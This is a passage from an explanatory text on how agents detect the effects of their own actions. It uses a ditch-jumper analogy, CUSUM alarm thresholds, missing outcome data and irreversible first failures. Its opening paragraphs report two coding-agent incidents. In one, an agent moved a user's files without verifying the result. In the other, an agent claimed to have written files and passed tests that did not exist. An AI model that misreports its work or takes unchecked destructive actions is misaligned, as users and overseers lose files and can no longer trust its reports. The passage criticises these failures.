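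The dispute doesn't affect what the agent should have done. It could have moved one file, looked for it in the new folder, and stopped when it wasn't there. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after checking the copies would have been safer. One commenter noted that the agent repeatedly said it could see only its project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside that folder. If so, the agent couldn't check the result itself and should have asked Gupta to look before continuing.

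A later complaint on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity bug* (2026), describes a similar failure in another Google coding tool. The agent reported that it had written several files and its tests had passed, but the user found none of the files on the disk. The agent later said it had treated a simulated copy of the disk as the real one. This is a single user's report, and the agent's explanation is no better evidence than Gemini's. Still, a monitor needs observations from the real disk, because comparing one prediction with another can't reveal an error in either.

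### What monitoring misses

Some effects come too late for the agent to connect them with its actions. Mendoza and colleagues' program handles delay by keeping each prediction on a list until the robots can check it. This works only for effects the planner predicted, and the jumper did not predict that the farmer would dig. After the farmer widens the ditch and the jumper's chance of success drops to 0.60, a CUSUM with an alarm level of 5 takes about six jumps to raise an alarm. Even then, the jumper may conclude only that the ditch is wider, without suspecting that its own footprints led the farmer to widen it.

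Other results never reach the agent. If the jumper records its jumps only when it gets across, its recorded success rate is 100 per cent on any ground. When one opponent intercepted a pass, Mendoza and colleagues recorded a failure for that opponent and no information about the others, because nobody could know whether the others would have reached the ball. Counting the missing results as successful passes would have made the other opponents look harmless.

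An agent can also explain its failures away. The jumper might blame each fall on a gust of wind. A gust would explain one fall as well as a low success rate would, but several in a row are unlikely. If a gust strong enough to cause a fall comes along on one jump in twenty, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 8,000. The agent can also carry a wind gauge to check. Officials who blame a widening trade deficit on unusual events have a harder time checking, because they can't rerun a year of trade. They can at least state in advance which results would count against their policy and which outside events would excuse those results.

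The most serious gap is that the agent may not be able to undo its first failure. With an alarm level of 5, the jumper falls about twice on wet ground before the alarm goes off. If one fall in ten cripples the jumper, it has roughly a one in five chance of being crippled before it learns anything. Even with the level lowered to 3, it has to fall once to set off the alarm. To learn without falling, it would need some earlier sign, such as a foot that slips a little on a successful jump.
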